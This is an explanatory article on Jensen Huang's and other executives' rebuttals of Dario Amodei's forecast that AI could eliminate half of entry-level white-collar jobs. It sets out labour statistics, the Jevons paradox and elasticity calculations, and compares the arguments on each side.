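# Jensen Huang's rebuttal of Dario Amodei and other executives' dismissals of AI job-loss forecasts

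## Amodei's forecast and the June 2025 exchange with Huang

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years and push US unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Two weeks later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. Anthropic replied the same day. Several other executives and investors have since called forecasts like Amodei's overstated.

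Amodei studied physics and then biology before he moved into AI research. At OpenAI, he led the development of GPT-3, an early large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text and computer code). He left in December 2020 to found Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models. Most of its revenue comes from companies that build Claude into their products, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), a profile by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. Around the time of the forecast, that revenue grew from an annual rate of $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July.

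Nvidia supplies the chips used by much of the AI industry, and Anthropic is one of its customers. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) describes Nvidia as the most valuable company in the world.

Both men have money at stake in what the public believes about AI. A warning that AI will soon do the work of junior staff also implies that Anthropic's product is capable. Nvidia does best when many companies build AI and many more adopt it. These interests don't show that either man is wrong, but each side has used the other's interest as an argument.

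### The forecast as published

The news site Axios published Amodei's forecast on 28 May 2025, in an article based on an interview with him at his San Francisco office. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, AI could "wipe out" half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The article lists technology, finance, law, consulting and "other white-collar professions" as fields at risk.

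Those figures appear in Axios's paraphrase, which uses the word "could" and gives no probability. Amodei's closest direct quote describes a scenario in which AI cures cancer, the economy grows by 10% a year, the budget balances, "and 20% of people don't have jobs". Axios called this one very possible scenario in his mind.

Axios also described how Amodei and others feared the job losses would happen. In this scenario, AI companies keep improving their models until they match or beat people at more and more tasks. The government says little, and most workers take little notice. Then, "almost overnight", business leaders see how much money they could save. They stop creating new jobs, stop replacing people who leave, and finally replace existing staff with AI agents, systems that carry out work on their own.

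The article cited 6,000 layoffs at Microsoft, 1,500 corporate job cuts at Walmart and 500 at the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike as early signs. Of the three companies, Axios quoted only CrowdStrike as naming AI. But Anthropic's own research at the time indicated that people mostly used its models to help them do a job. Amodei's forecast depends heavily on AI doing more of the job itself, which he expected in "as little as a couple of years or less".

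Amodei said he wanted the government and other AI companies to prepare. Among other measures, he proposed a "token tax", named after the small chunks of text by which AI companies measure and bill the use of a model. Companies would give the government perhaps 3% of their revenue from customers' use of their models, and the government would redistribute it. He added that the tax was obviously not in his own economic interest. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $3 billion a year in May 2025, so it would have owed about $90 million a year. Axios suggested that the tax could eventually raise trillions of dollars, but didn't say over what period. To raise even $1 trillion in a single year at 3%, AI companies would need about $33 trillion in sales, which is more than the whole US economy produced in 2025.

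### The forecast in numbers of people

The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force that has no job and is looking for one. The labour force consists of people who are working and people who are looking for work, so it leaves out most students, retired people and anyone else who has stopped searching. For May 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *The Employment Situation* (2025), put the US labour force at 170.5 million people, of whom 7.2 million were unemployed. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the official rate of 4.2%. (In October 2026 the rate was 4.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).)

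The table below applies Amodei's range to the same labour force. The last column shows how many entry-level white-collar jobs the country would need to have for the loss of half of them to cause the rise in unemployment by itself, assuming everyone who lost one kept looking for work and found none.

| Unemployment rate | People unemployed | Increase on May 2025 | Entry-level white-collar jobs required |
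|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2% (May 2025) | 7.2 million | – | – |
| 10% | 17.1 million | 9.8 million | 19.6 million |
| 20% | 34.1 million | 26.9 million | 53.7 million |

The lower end is conceivable on these terms, since 19.6 million is about 12% of the 163.3 million people then employed. The upper end is much harder to reach because it would require a third of all American workers to hold entry-level office jobs. A rate of 20% therefore implies large losses elsewhere too, whether among more senior staff or in businesses whose customers have lost their pay. Axios wrote of "tens of millions of jobs", but neither it nor Amodei explained how the two parts of the forecast fit together.

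The article never defines "entry-level white-collar", which makes the jobs half of the forecast harder to check. Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, spoke in the same article of administrative, managerial and tech jobs for people under 30. Aneesh Raman of LinkedIn, whom Axios also cited, had in mind junior software developers, junior paralegals and first-year law associates, a far smaller group. Whether half of the jobs have gone could depend entirely on which list one uses. The unemployment half is easier to check because the unemployment rate has an official definition and is released monthly.

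The unemployment rate can also miss some of the harm that Amodei described, because a graduate who gives up looking for a first job is no longer counted as unemployed. A freeze on junior hiring could therefore do a good deal of damage before the rate moved much. In May 2025 about 6.0 million people outside the labour force wanted a job, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics did not count them as unemployed because they had not searched in the previous four weeks or could not start work. The number of people in work fell by 696,000 that month, but the unemployment rate stayed at 4.2% because the labour force shrank by 625,000. Monthly changes in this survey are noisy, and the Bureau treats only those above roughly 600,000 as statistically significant.

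Counted from publication, the forecast's one-to-five-year window runs from May 2026 to May 2030. Fortune's *At Davos, CEOs said AI isn't coming for jobs as fast* reported that Amodei repeated the forecast in January 2026, both at Davos and in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, saying that half of entry-level white-collar jobs would go within one to five years. Taken literally, the restatement moves the closing date to January 2031, but May 2030 remains the deadline for the original forecast.

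Amodei told Kantrowitz in July 2025 that his warnings were "often extrapolations about the future where no one can be sure". In the transcript published by The Singju Post (2025), he put the chance that AI models would stop improving within two years at perhaps 20 or 25%, and said that in that case his warnings would look "totally silly". He was even less confident about how quickly companies would adopt the technology, which is a serious qualification because job losses depend largely on what employers do.

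### What Huang said in Paris

Huang was in Paris on 11 June 2025 for VivaTech, one of Europe's largest technology fairs. On stage he called AI "the greatest equalizer of people the world has ever created", as Adamson and Chan (2025), in *Nvidia chief calls AI 'the greatest equalizer'*, reported. At a press briefing the same day a questioner brought up Amodei's forecast. Huang answered that he "pretty much" disagreed with almost everything Amodei says, and attributed three beliefs to him. The account in Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*, gives them as follows:

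- AI is "so scary that only they should do it", where "they" means Anthropic.
- AI is "so expensive, nobody else should do it".
- AI is "so incredibly powerful that everyone will lose their jobs", which, Huang added, "explains why they should be the only company building it".

Only the last of these concerns employment, and even there Huang presented the jobs forecast as a motive for wanting a monopoly. He told the briefing that it did not make sense to him for Amodei to predict such losses while implying that Anthropic alone should develop the technology, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Rebuts Anthropic CEO’s Dire Prediction of AI Taking Jobs* (2025). The complaint would have had some force if Amodei had made both claims, because a company that expects its product to put millions of people out of work needs a good reason to ask for sole control of it.

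But Huang's paraphrase, "Everyone will lose their jobs", is much stronger than the original forecast and easier to reject. Amodei had spoken of losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and of unemployment reaching 20% at worst. A year later, in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), Huang again rejected a stronger claim than Amodei's, dismissing as "complete nonsense" the idea that AI would "destroy half of the American jobs". He named nobody, but half of the jobs in the May 2025 figures would be about 82 million, three times the increase in unemployment at the top of Amodei's range. Journalists have also overstated the forecast. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, wrote that Amodei had predicted the end of half of all white-collar jobs, omitting the words "entry-level".

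Huang's view of employment was less absolute than his opening line suggested. "Everybody's jobs will be changed," he said in Paris. "Some jobs will be obsolete, but many jobs are going to be created." He expected the gains to outweigh the losses because, he said, companies that become more productive hire more people. He and Amodei agreed that AI would destroy some jobs, but differed over how many, how fast, and whether new jobs would make up for them. Huang offered no figure or date on any of these points.

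In the rest of his answer, Huang argued that safe and responsible AI development has to happen openly. "Don't do it in a dark room and tell me it's safe," Nolan quotes him as saying. As PYMNTS summarised his reasoning, a dangerous technology is safer when many people can inspect it than when one company keeps it to itself. This argument has little bearing on job losses, because employers could replace junior staff just as easily with a model that anyone may inspect.

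### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's spokesperson responded to the monopoly charge first, saying, "Dario has never claimed that 'only Anthropic' can build safe and powerful AI." The spokesperson cited Amodei's public support for a national transparency standard that would require AI developers, including Anthropic, to tell the public and policymakers about their models' capabilities and risks. Such a standard presupposes that several companies are building AI, so it counts against the charge as Huang worded it. Huang had not quoted Amodei asking for Anthropic to be the only builder.

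On employment, the spokesperson said that Amodei had "raised concerns about the economic impact of AI—particularly on entry-level jobs" and that he stood by these positions. The same wording appears in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic fires back at Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. The reply gave no evidence for the forecast and omitted its figures (the half, the 10-20% and the five years). Huang, who had just agreed that some jobs would become obsolete, could largely have shared the general concern that remained. Anthropic also did not respond to Huang's point about building in the open.

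### The quarrel after June 2025

Amodei responded on Kantrowitz's Big Technology podcast on 30 July 2025. Kantrowitz summarised Huang and other critics as saying that Amodei thinks only he can build AI safely and so wants to control the industry. Amodei called this "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard". He said Anthropic was instead aiming for a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a safety practice and others feel pressure to copy it. His main example, in the transcript from The Singju Post, was the responsible scaling policy, a published commitment to stricter safeguards as models become more capable. Anthropic issued the first one and encouraged its competitors to follow.

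An Nvidia spokesperson then made a different accusation, telling Big Technology that "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source will only stifle innovation". Regulatory capture happens when a powerful company shapes its industry's rules to its own advantage. Open source here refers to AI models that anyone can download and run. Anthropic does not release Claude this way. This accusation is harder to dismiss than Huang's original one because it requires only that Amodei favour rules that an established company can afford and a newcomer cannot, whether or not he said anything about being the sole builder. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a September 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, made this case, arguing that heavier regulation would probably entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors.

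Whether that is true depends on the rule. A duty to publish test results might burden a small developer more than a large one, while a 3% tax on revenue would cost the biggest sellers the most. Nvidia also had a commercial grievance against Amodei, who had called for limits on exports of advanced chips to China. Nvidia sells those chips and had just won a rollback of some export limits. On the podcast, Amodei complained that people running companies worth trillions of dollars were attributing "bizarre motives" to him, when Anthropic was worth about $60 billion.

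The accusation about motives has outlasted the dispute over jobs. In July 2026 Huang told Axios that some companies "hope that the government would be helpful in creating regulations to their advantage". On 29 September 2026 President Trump gave a lunch at the White House for about two dozen chief executives, several of whom agreed to sign a statement of principles on AI safety. Huang and others questioned Amodei there about his public warnings, according to a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources and relayed by Stan in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (2026). A Chinese summary of the Journal's report, 凤凰网's *黄仁勋等科技领袖私下游说Anthropic CEO 质疑AI警告过于极端* (2026), places the conversation after the meal, in a smaller group that was settling the wording of the principles in the Roosevelt Room.

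The executives wanted to know why Amodei spoke in such extreme terms about the capabilities and risks of AI models. He reportedly answered that it was important to be honest with the public about the models and not to play down the risks. Neither Stan nor 凤凰网 says the conversation covered his jobs forecast, though 凤凰网 lists his warnings of extreme unemployment among the reasons he had become a target in Washington and Silicon Valley.

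## Why Huang expects more jobs, and how Amodei answers

Huang told reporters in Paris in June 2025 that companies hire more people when they become more productive. He explained why in interviews, podcasts and keynotes over the following year. Amodei discussed the same reasoning in two long essays and at a press briefing, and he accepts more of it than their quarrel suggests.

### Productivity and ideas

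In July 2025 Huang told CNN, "If the world runs out of ideas, then productivity gains translates to job loss," as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Jensen Huang says AI isn’t likely to cause mass layoffs*. A company that needs fewer hours to make its product can cut staff or use the spare hours for work it had no time for before. Huang expects companies to take on new work because he thinks they have many more ideas than people to carry them out. He added that productivity and employment had risen together over the last 300 years. In January 2026 he was still only "fairly confident" that AI would lead to more hiring, according to Fore (2026) in *The job market is broken*.

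History supports Huang on the total number of jobs, although that number would have risen anyway as the population grew. Machines also took over most of the work people did in 1800 without leaving most people permanently unemployed, which is better evidence for him. But Amodei's forecast covers five years, and a 300-year trend can include very bad decades.

Huang repeated his condition at a Milken Institute conference in May 2026. He said he would concede that automation will make more and more people unemployed if today's work is "all the work that humanity ever wants to do" (transcript, Milken Institute, *Leading in the Age of AI*, 2026), but he thinks we are nowhere near that point. In an interview at about the same time with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, he accused pessimists of assuming that the world needs a fixed billion lines of code a day, and said it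 needs a trillion. *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'* (Ma, 2026) reports both numbers, which look like illustrations rather than measurements. Economists call the mistake Huang describes the lump-of-labour fallacy, the assumption that an economy has a fixed amount of work to share out.

### Task and purpose

Huang's best-known argument separates a job's tasks from its purpose. The two are "related, not the same", he said on the Lex Fridman podcast in March 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. A software engineer's task is to write code, but the job's purpose is to solve problems and spot new needs. If AI writes the code, the engineer has more time for that purpose. At the Milken conference, Huang used himself as an example, saying that he spends all day typing and talking, and that he works harder than ever even though AI can do both.

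His main example there was radiology. A famous computer scientist had predicted that radiologists would be the first to lose their jobs, because software would read scans better than people can. (Huang didn't name him, but Geoffrey Hinton made a similar prediction in 2016.) Huang said the prediction was right about the software but wrong about the jobs. With AI reading the scans, he said, radiologists could study more of them and see more patients, so hospitals earned more from radiology and wanted more radiologists. He gave no employment figures.

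The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have a more formal version of this idea, which the think tank EIG sets out in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. When machines take over some of a worker's tasks, demand for labour falls (the displacement effect). It recovers if innovation creates new tasks that people do better (the reinstatement effect), and it may also recover if higher productivity leads customers to buy more. Huang's radiologists gain in this last way. The framework does not guarantee that the gains will exceed the losses.

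The distinction between task and purpose explains how a job can survive the automation of its main task, but not how many people an employer will still need to do it. If a hospital's twelve radiologists can read scans twice as fast, it needs only six of them unless it finds more patients or gives each patient more scans.

Huang also conceded at the Milken conference that there are "some jobs that are just basically the task", such as answering a restaurant's telephone. He suggested that the receptionist could look after customers instead. This concession matters for Amodei's forecast because junior office workers often do the routine tasks that senior staff hand down. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, makes this point about law firms, where more demand for legal services is good for partners but not for first-year associates whose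 document review AI has taken over. Asked about dislocation, Huang said that a graduate who is expert with AI will get a job ahead of one who is not. That may well be true, but it doesn't address how many jobs there will be, which is what the dispute is about.

Huang said that if everyone had believed the prediction about radiology, the world would now be short of radiologists. He told the Special Competitive Studies Project that warnings could cause a similar shortage in software by persuading graduates not to become engineers. He also called it "ridiculous" there to scare people with the claim that AI will eliminate 50% of entry-level jobs, and blamed chief executives with a "God complex". He named nobody, but the claim is much closer to Amodei's actual forecast than the versions Huang has rejected elsewhere. The worry about students is reasonable, but if Amodei turns out to be right, students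 who trusted Huang will have spent years training for jobs that no longer exist.

### The jobs Huang counts

Huang said in the same interview that AI had created more than half a million jobs in the last few years. This is his own estimate, and Ma reports no dataset behind it. Telecom Live's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI has created 500,000-plus jobs* quotes his reasoning that companies using AI grow faster and "when they grow faster, they hire more people". But a company that is already growing has more money to spend on AI, so the growth may have come first. The company may also have taken its new customers from a competitor that then cut staff. Huang's figure doesn't subtract the jobs AI has removed, so it doesn't measure whether AI has added jobs overall.

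Some of the jobs Huang expects come from building the AI industry. At the Milken conference he listed chip plants, computer plants and "AI factories", his term for data centres. He also said investors had put $100 billion into start-ups in the previous year and "those all went to jobs". At $200,000 per person, $100 billion would pay half a million people for one year, but only if the start-ups spent nothing on computing. Huang had told the same audience that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to get more computing capacity.

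Huang again pointed to construction in late August 2026, telling Fox Business that the new plants were creating hundreds of thousands of jobs, according to Fortune (2026). These jobs help electricians and plumbers but do little for a junior paralegal. They also may not last, since Huang spoke in May of "hundreds of thousands of jobs for the next four or five years".

His claim about software engineers has firmer support. Ma cites data from the hiring site Indeed that show rising demand for them. The data come from advertised vacancies, which indicate demand but may not match the number of people hired. A rise in the total could also hide a fall in junior vacancies.

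### The Jevons paradox in numbers

Huang made his strongest statement in a keynote in Taipei on 1 June 2026: "People talk about AI reducing jobs—complete nonsense," as quoted in PC Gamer's *'People talk about AI reducing jobs, complete nonsense'* (2026). As evidence, he cited GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the number of commits (saved batches of changes) on the site nearly tripled between 2023 and early 2026, while the number of professional developers did not. Huang put the developers' combined pay at $3 trillion a year and the value of the work they could now do at $9 trillion. He argued that any employer would want more engineers on those terms.

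The $9 trillion appears to be the $3 trillion multiplied by three, which assumes that each commit is worth as much as it was before AI made commits easy to produce. PC Gamer found the source of the numbers unclear. Huang also said that companies would hire fewer engineers if "that line was flat". The line seems to stand for output, and Huang is right that hiring depends on it, because higher productivity creates jobs only if output grows faster than productivity.

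This is a version of the Jevons paradox. The British economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in the 19th century that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. Better engines made steam power cheaper, and people found enough new uses for it to outweigh the coal saved. Huang's argument applies the same reasoning to human work instead of coal.

Whether the paradox occurs depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Suppose AI lets each worker produce *A* times as much as before.

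- The price falls to 1/*A* of its old level.
- Customers buy *A*^*e* times as much.
- Each worker now produces *A* times as much, so employers need *A*^*e* ÷ *A*, or *A*^(*e*−1), times as many workers.

Suppose 100 lawyers together draft 1,000 contracts a month, then AI doubles their productivity and the price of a contract halves. If *e* is 1.5, clients order about 2,830 contracts a month. Each lawyer can now draft 20, so the work requires 141 lawyers, a rise of 41%. If *e* is 0.5, clients order about 1,410 contracts, and 71 lawyers can do the work, a fall of 29%.

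Suppose instead that AI does 90% of the work. A lawyer who spends all day on the remaining tenth can finish ten times as many contracts, so *A* is 10. With an elasticity of 0.7, clients order about five times as many contracts, and the number of lawyers halves.

| Elasticity (*e*) | Change in jobs if productivity doubles | Change in jobs if productivity rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −29% | −68% |
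| 0.7 | −19% | −50% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | +41% | +216% |

Jobs increase only when *e* is above 1, meaning clients spend more on contracts in total even though each one costs less. Huang's GitHub figures don't show this. If the same number of developers had produced three times as much, *e* would be exactly 1 and AI would have created no programming jobs. Demand for software may well be more elastic than that, since many businesses want programs nobody has had time to write. But demand for company audits probably isn't, because the law largely determines how many there are.

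The example also relies on two generous assumptions. It treats wages as the only cost, so the whole productivity gain reaches the customer. If wages were half the cost of a contract and other costs stayed the same, doubling the lawyers' productivity would cut the price by only a quarter. With *e* at 1.5, employment would then fall by 23% instead of rising by 41%, and *e* would need to be above 2.4 for employment to grow. The example also holds wages fixed. If lawyers' pay rose with their productivity, the price would fall less and clients would order fewer extra contracts.

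The calculation covers only one market, which works in Huang's favour. Clients who pay less for contracts can spend the savings elsewhere, and the businesses they buy from may hire. Huang's talk of ideas is about this wider economy, where companies making new products can employ people whose old work has become cheap.

The most important assumption in Huang's dispute with Amodei is that people keep the part of the job that AI cannot do. With an elasticity of 1.5, the formula gives about three times as many jobs when AI does 90% of the work and ten times as many when it does 99%, though real demand would probably run out long before that. When AI does all of the work, the employer needs no workers, however many contracts clients order.

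### Amodei's answer

Amodei tells the history of farming in much the same way in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Better ploughs made farmers more productive and raised their wages. Threshing machines and seed drills then took over parts of the job. Even with machines doing 90% of the work, he writes, farmers could do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, and their number may have kept growing. Farm employment collapsed only when combine harvesters and tractors did nearly everything. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and only a few percent do now. The workers moved to factories and later to offices, and the economy returned to full employment.

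So Amodei does not believe the amount of work is fixed, although he says critics have accused him of this lump of labour fallacy. He thinks AI could follow the same path as farm machinery but would "bet pretty strongly against it".

One reason is that AI companies can train models to do the part of a job still left to people. When a machine makes widgets but cannot load its own raw material, people can earn a living by loading it. But AI companies test each model for weaknesses, collect examples of the tasks it fails at, and train the next model on them. Amodei recalls that early image generators drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, which many people took for a permanent flaw. He says most such gaps close within months. If he is right, the 10% that protects the lawyers in the example will protect them only temporarily.

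Amodei also argues that displaced workers will have no similar jobs to move to. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require much the same general abilities. If a technology disrupted only one of these fields, workers could move to the others, but AI is disrupting all three at once. It would also be good at many of the new jobs that economic growth creates. Amodei therefore calls AI "a general labor substitute for humans". This is his most direct answer to Huang, because he accepts that there will always be more work to do but disputes that people will do it.

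In the essay, Amodei writes that AI went in two years from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers at Anthropic, and that people cannot retrain at that pace. But he concedes that speed alone only makes the transition more painful and does not stop the labour market from recovering. A severe shock within five years could happen even if AI is not a general substitute for human labour, but his case for lasting unemployment depends on that claim.

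Amodei also argues that AI is advancing upward from the bottom of the range of human ability, having gone from a mediocre programmer to a very strong one. It may therefore displace people of lower intellectual ability across many occupations, and retraining can't change that ability. He fears that they could become an unemployed or very badly paid underclass.

He then takes up several objections:

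- Many companies will be slow to adopt AI. Amodei agrees, and says this is why he gave a range of one to five years when he expects the technology itself to be ready well before the end of it. But slow adoption will "merely buy us time", and start-ups may overtake companies that wait.
- People can move to physical work. Machines already do much of it, he replies, and AI will speed up the development of robots.
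- Some work needs a human touch. He is less sure here, but doubts that there is enough of it to employ nearly everyone.
- People will keep a comparative advantage. Even if AI is better at everything, it could still pay to leave people the work at which they are least far behind. Amodei answers that when AI is thousands of times more productive, the trouble of dealing with a person may cost more than the person's work is worth. Wages could also become very low.

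Amodei's reply about human touch is his weakest. He bases it on customer service, people who find AI more patient than a therapist, and his sister's experience with Claude during a difficult pregnancy. His argument about closing gaps has better support, at least for tasks that a company can collect and score, but it is less convincing when a client wants a particular person to take responsibility for the result.

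The essay also changes the wording of the forecast. In May 2025, Axios wrote that AI could "wipe out" half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Amodei writes in one place that AI could "displace" half of them and in another that half will be "disrupted". Huang could easily accept "disrupted", since he says AI will change every job.

### Amodei's statements in May and June 2026

On 5 May 2026 Amodei spoke at an Anthropic press briefing in New York alongside Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive. He said that if you automate 90% of a job, "then everyone does the 10% of the job", and that this 10% expands to fill their time and makes them ten times as productive. He credited the argument to the economists Alex Imas and Torsten Slok, and mentioned the Jevons paradox and Amdahl's law.

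Amdahl's law, from computer science, holds that the part of a process that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole. If AI does 90% of a job instantly and a person still does the rest at the old pace, the job takes a tenth of the time, so productivity can rise at most tenfold. The law explains why the person remains valuable, but predicting how many such people employers will want requires the elasticity.

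Amodei qualified the argument almost immediately. "AI is moving faster than all these previous technologies," he said, and straining a system more than usual could cause a big disruption. He also said companies could choose to do the same with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or to do more with the same resources, which takes creativity.

Lichtenberg presented these remarks as a change of narrative and wondered whether Amodei had seen new evidence or had found pessimism too politically damaging. The change was smaller than it sounded, because Amodei had made the same 90% argument in his January essay. He used it there to describe a middle stage before machines do nearly everything, and in May he focused on that stage.

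By June Amodei was emphasising the final stage again. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published with a set of policy proposals, he saw "a decent possibility" that AI would cause "significant enduring job loss" whatever anyone did, and that this might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" because it replicates human thinking so broadly. In a footnote he warned that the pace of AI may overwhelm both the Jevons paradox and comparative advantage. He denied trying to be a "prophet of doom" and said he had issued his warnings to give people time to prepare.

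Fortune (2026) nevertheless wrote in late July that Amodei had walked his prediction back. An article Fortune (2026) had published four days earlier makes clear that this fits his remarks in May but not his June essay. The essay claims "a decent possibility" of lasting job loss. This is stronger in one respect than the original forecast, which did not say how long the unemployment would last, but it is harder to test because it gives no number or date.

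Anthropic is more cautious still. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) says it cannot tell how much displacement to expect, or whether to expect a temporary shock or a permanent fall in demand for human labour. It plans for several scenarios, including unemployment of about 5% and about 10%, but does not say how likely each one is.

### Where the two men agree and part

Huang and Amodei both expect AI to eliminate some jobs. They also agree that the amount of work in the world is not fixed and that earlier technologies left people with plenty to do. They get on better than their public exchanges suggest. At the Milken conference, Huang called Anthropic "an incredible company" and said that he and Amodei could work together without agreeing.

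Huang and Amodei disagree about who will do the new work. Huang would expect mass unemployment only if people ran out of ideas. Amodei expects no shortage of ideas, but thinks AI may carry out most of them. He has predicted that one person with AI will be able to build a billion-dollar company, and says teams of a few people already run businesses with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. If such companies become common, Huang's rule that faster growth brings more hiring will no longer hold.

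Huang and Amodei also want different things from the public and the government. In May, Huang said his greatest concern was that frightening stories would make Americans too afraid of AI to use it. He said the country owed its gains from the last industrial revolution to applying the technology quickly. If unemployment reaches about 10%, Anthropic supports, in its framework, government rules to manage how quickly companies displace workers.

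## Other executives and investors who called the forecasts overstated

The investor Mark Cuban rejected Amodei's forecast before Huang did, responding on Bluesky on 28 May 2025, the day Axios published it. Over the following year several executives, investors and a White House adviser also called such forecasts overstated. Most of them expect AI to destroy some jobs, but they give different reasons for thinking the damage will be limited.

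### New companies and industries

Cuban wrote that the United States once had more than two million secretaries, and separate staff who took dictation. He called them "the original white collar displacements" and predicted that AI would lead to new companies that would raise total employment (Davis, 2025, *‘Original White Collar Displacements’*). Secretaries are a closer comparison than farmhands because they worked in offices. But a word processor could not do the other office jobs a secretary might move to, and Amodei expects AI to do many of them.

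David Solomon, chief executive of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, has made a similar argument several times. In November 2025 he told CNN that people find new businesses and new jobs, adding, "I don't believe it will be different this time". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Goldman Sachs CEO debunks AI job replacement hysteria* that Solomon accepted AI may mean fewer white-collar jobs but expected other parts of the economy to make up for them. His view is compatible with the first half of Amodei's forecast, the loss of white-collar jobs. "I'm not in the job apocalypse camp," he said on his bank's podcast in January 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *No ‘job apocalypse’* that he wanted Goldman to use the time AI saves to grow, and did not expect it to employ significantly fewer people.

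Solomon wrote in a New York Times op-ed in May 2026 that US civilian employment had grown by 145% since 1962 and that data-centre construction had added 200,000 jobs since 2022 (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*). The 145% growth is less impressive than it sounds, because the population grew by about 80% over the same period and many more women took paid work. The 200,000 construction jobs amount to about 0.1% of the labour force.

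Goldman's own economists expect a great deal of disruption. Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong estimated in January 2026 that AI could automate 25% of all work hours, Fortune (2026) reported. By July, Briggs was forecasting that AI would displace about 15 million US workers over ten years and that new jobs would absorb them, according to Market Signal's *Goldman Sachs Exchanges* (2026). Spread evenly, that is 1.5 million people a year, or less than 1% of the labour force. If all 15 million lost their jobs within five years and none found another, unemployment would rise from 4.2% to about 13%, which is within Amodei's range. Goldman's optimism therefore depends on workers losing jobs slowly and finding new ones quickly.

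Solomon sounded more cautious at the Economic Club of New York on 30 June 2026. In *The AI Productivity Boom with David Solomon* (2026), the event transcript, he rules out "massive structural unemployment" and expects "reasonably full employment" in ten years. But he also says AI is moving very quickly, that government and business should help if it hits certain groups hard, and that he is "very unsure" what will happen. His ten-year view does not contradict Amodei's original forecast, since unemployment could pass 10% in 2029 and return to normal by 2036.

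### No evidence so far

At a live recording of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork in San Francisco in June 2025, a host asked Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Brad Lightcap, then its chief operating officer, whether they agreed with Amodei's forecast. Altman said no, according to Barchart. "We have no evidence of this," Lightcap said, adding that OpenAI worked with every kind of business and had not yet seen any of them replace entry-level staff wholesale.

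Lightcap spoke in June 2025, about a month after Amodei, whose one-to-five-year window would not open until May 2026. Both men should therefore have expected no job losses yet. Lightcap's argument gets stronger with each year that passes without them.

Altman also said society has too much inertia for half of all jobs to disappear in a few years, even if the technology were ready, though Amodei had spoken only of half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Altman thought entry-level workers would do best because they are the most fluent with AI, and Lightcap said companies worried more about people who had done the same routine job for 30 years. Amodei, by contrast, saw entry-level workers as most at risk. Fluency with AI helps junior employees only while employers still need people to operate it.

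Altman also imagined a company that makes 100 times as much software with ten times as many people and earns 30 times as much money. The price of its software would fall by 70% while sales rose a hundredfold, which implies a price elasticity of demand of about 3.8. Employment grows in his example because he assumes customers would respond that strongly to lower prices, but he offered no evidence that they would. He conceded that whole categories of jobs might disappear, that there would be "real pain", and that the change would probably come faster than earlier ones.

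### Parts of jobs

David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House adviser on AI, told an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington in June 2025 that it is "very hard to replace a human job entirely" and easier to replace pieces of it. HCAMag's *White House AI czar downplays AI’s impact on employment* also quotes him as saying, "I don't think we're going to have 20% unemployment."

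In a post on X in August, he argued that AI models need context and a lot of prompting, that somebody has to check their output, and that they cannot set their own goals. He concluded that apocalyptic predictions of job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. But employers may need fewer people when AI takes over parts of workers' jobs.

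Sacks also accused what he called the "doomer cult" of contradicting itself over economic growth. He argued that anyone who believes AI is such a profound technology should also expect it to have a big effect on GDP. He said he could see growth of 4 or 5% a year. Amodei avoids this contradiction, since the scenario he gave Axios combined 20% unemployment with growth of 10% a year.

High unemployment and fast growth can occur together if output per worker rises fast enough. With a labour force of constant size, a rise in unemployment from 4.2% to 20% would cut the number of people in work by about a sixth. For the economy to still grow 10% a year for five years, output per worker would have to rise about 14% a year. Even growth of 4.5%, in the middle of Sacks's range, would require a rise of about 8% a year. US productivity has grown roughly 2% a year since the 1940s, so mass unemployment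 caused by AI should be easy to see in the productivity figures. Demand is a bigger problem for Amodei's scenario, because people who lose their pay buy less. Shareholders, companies or the government would have to spend much more for output to keep growing.

### Overstaffing and unlimited demand

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said on the 20VC podcast in March 2026 that the "entire labor displacement thing is 100% incorrect". He estimated that large companies are overstaffed by 25 to 75% because they hired too many people during the pandemic, and said AI gives them a "silver bullet excuse" to cut jobs. *Marc Andreessen says AI layoffs are a farce* (Angelo, 2026) quotes him as saying that "literally until December" AI was not good enough to do the work of the people they were dismissing.

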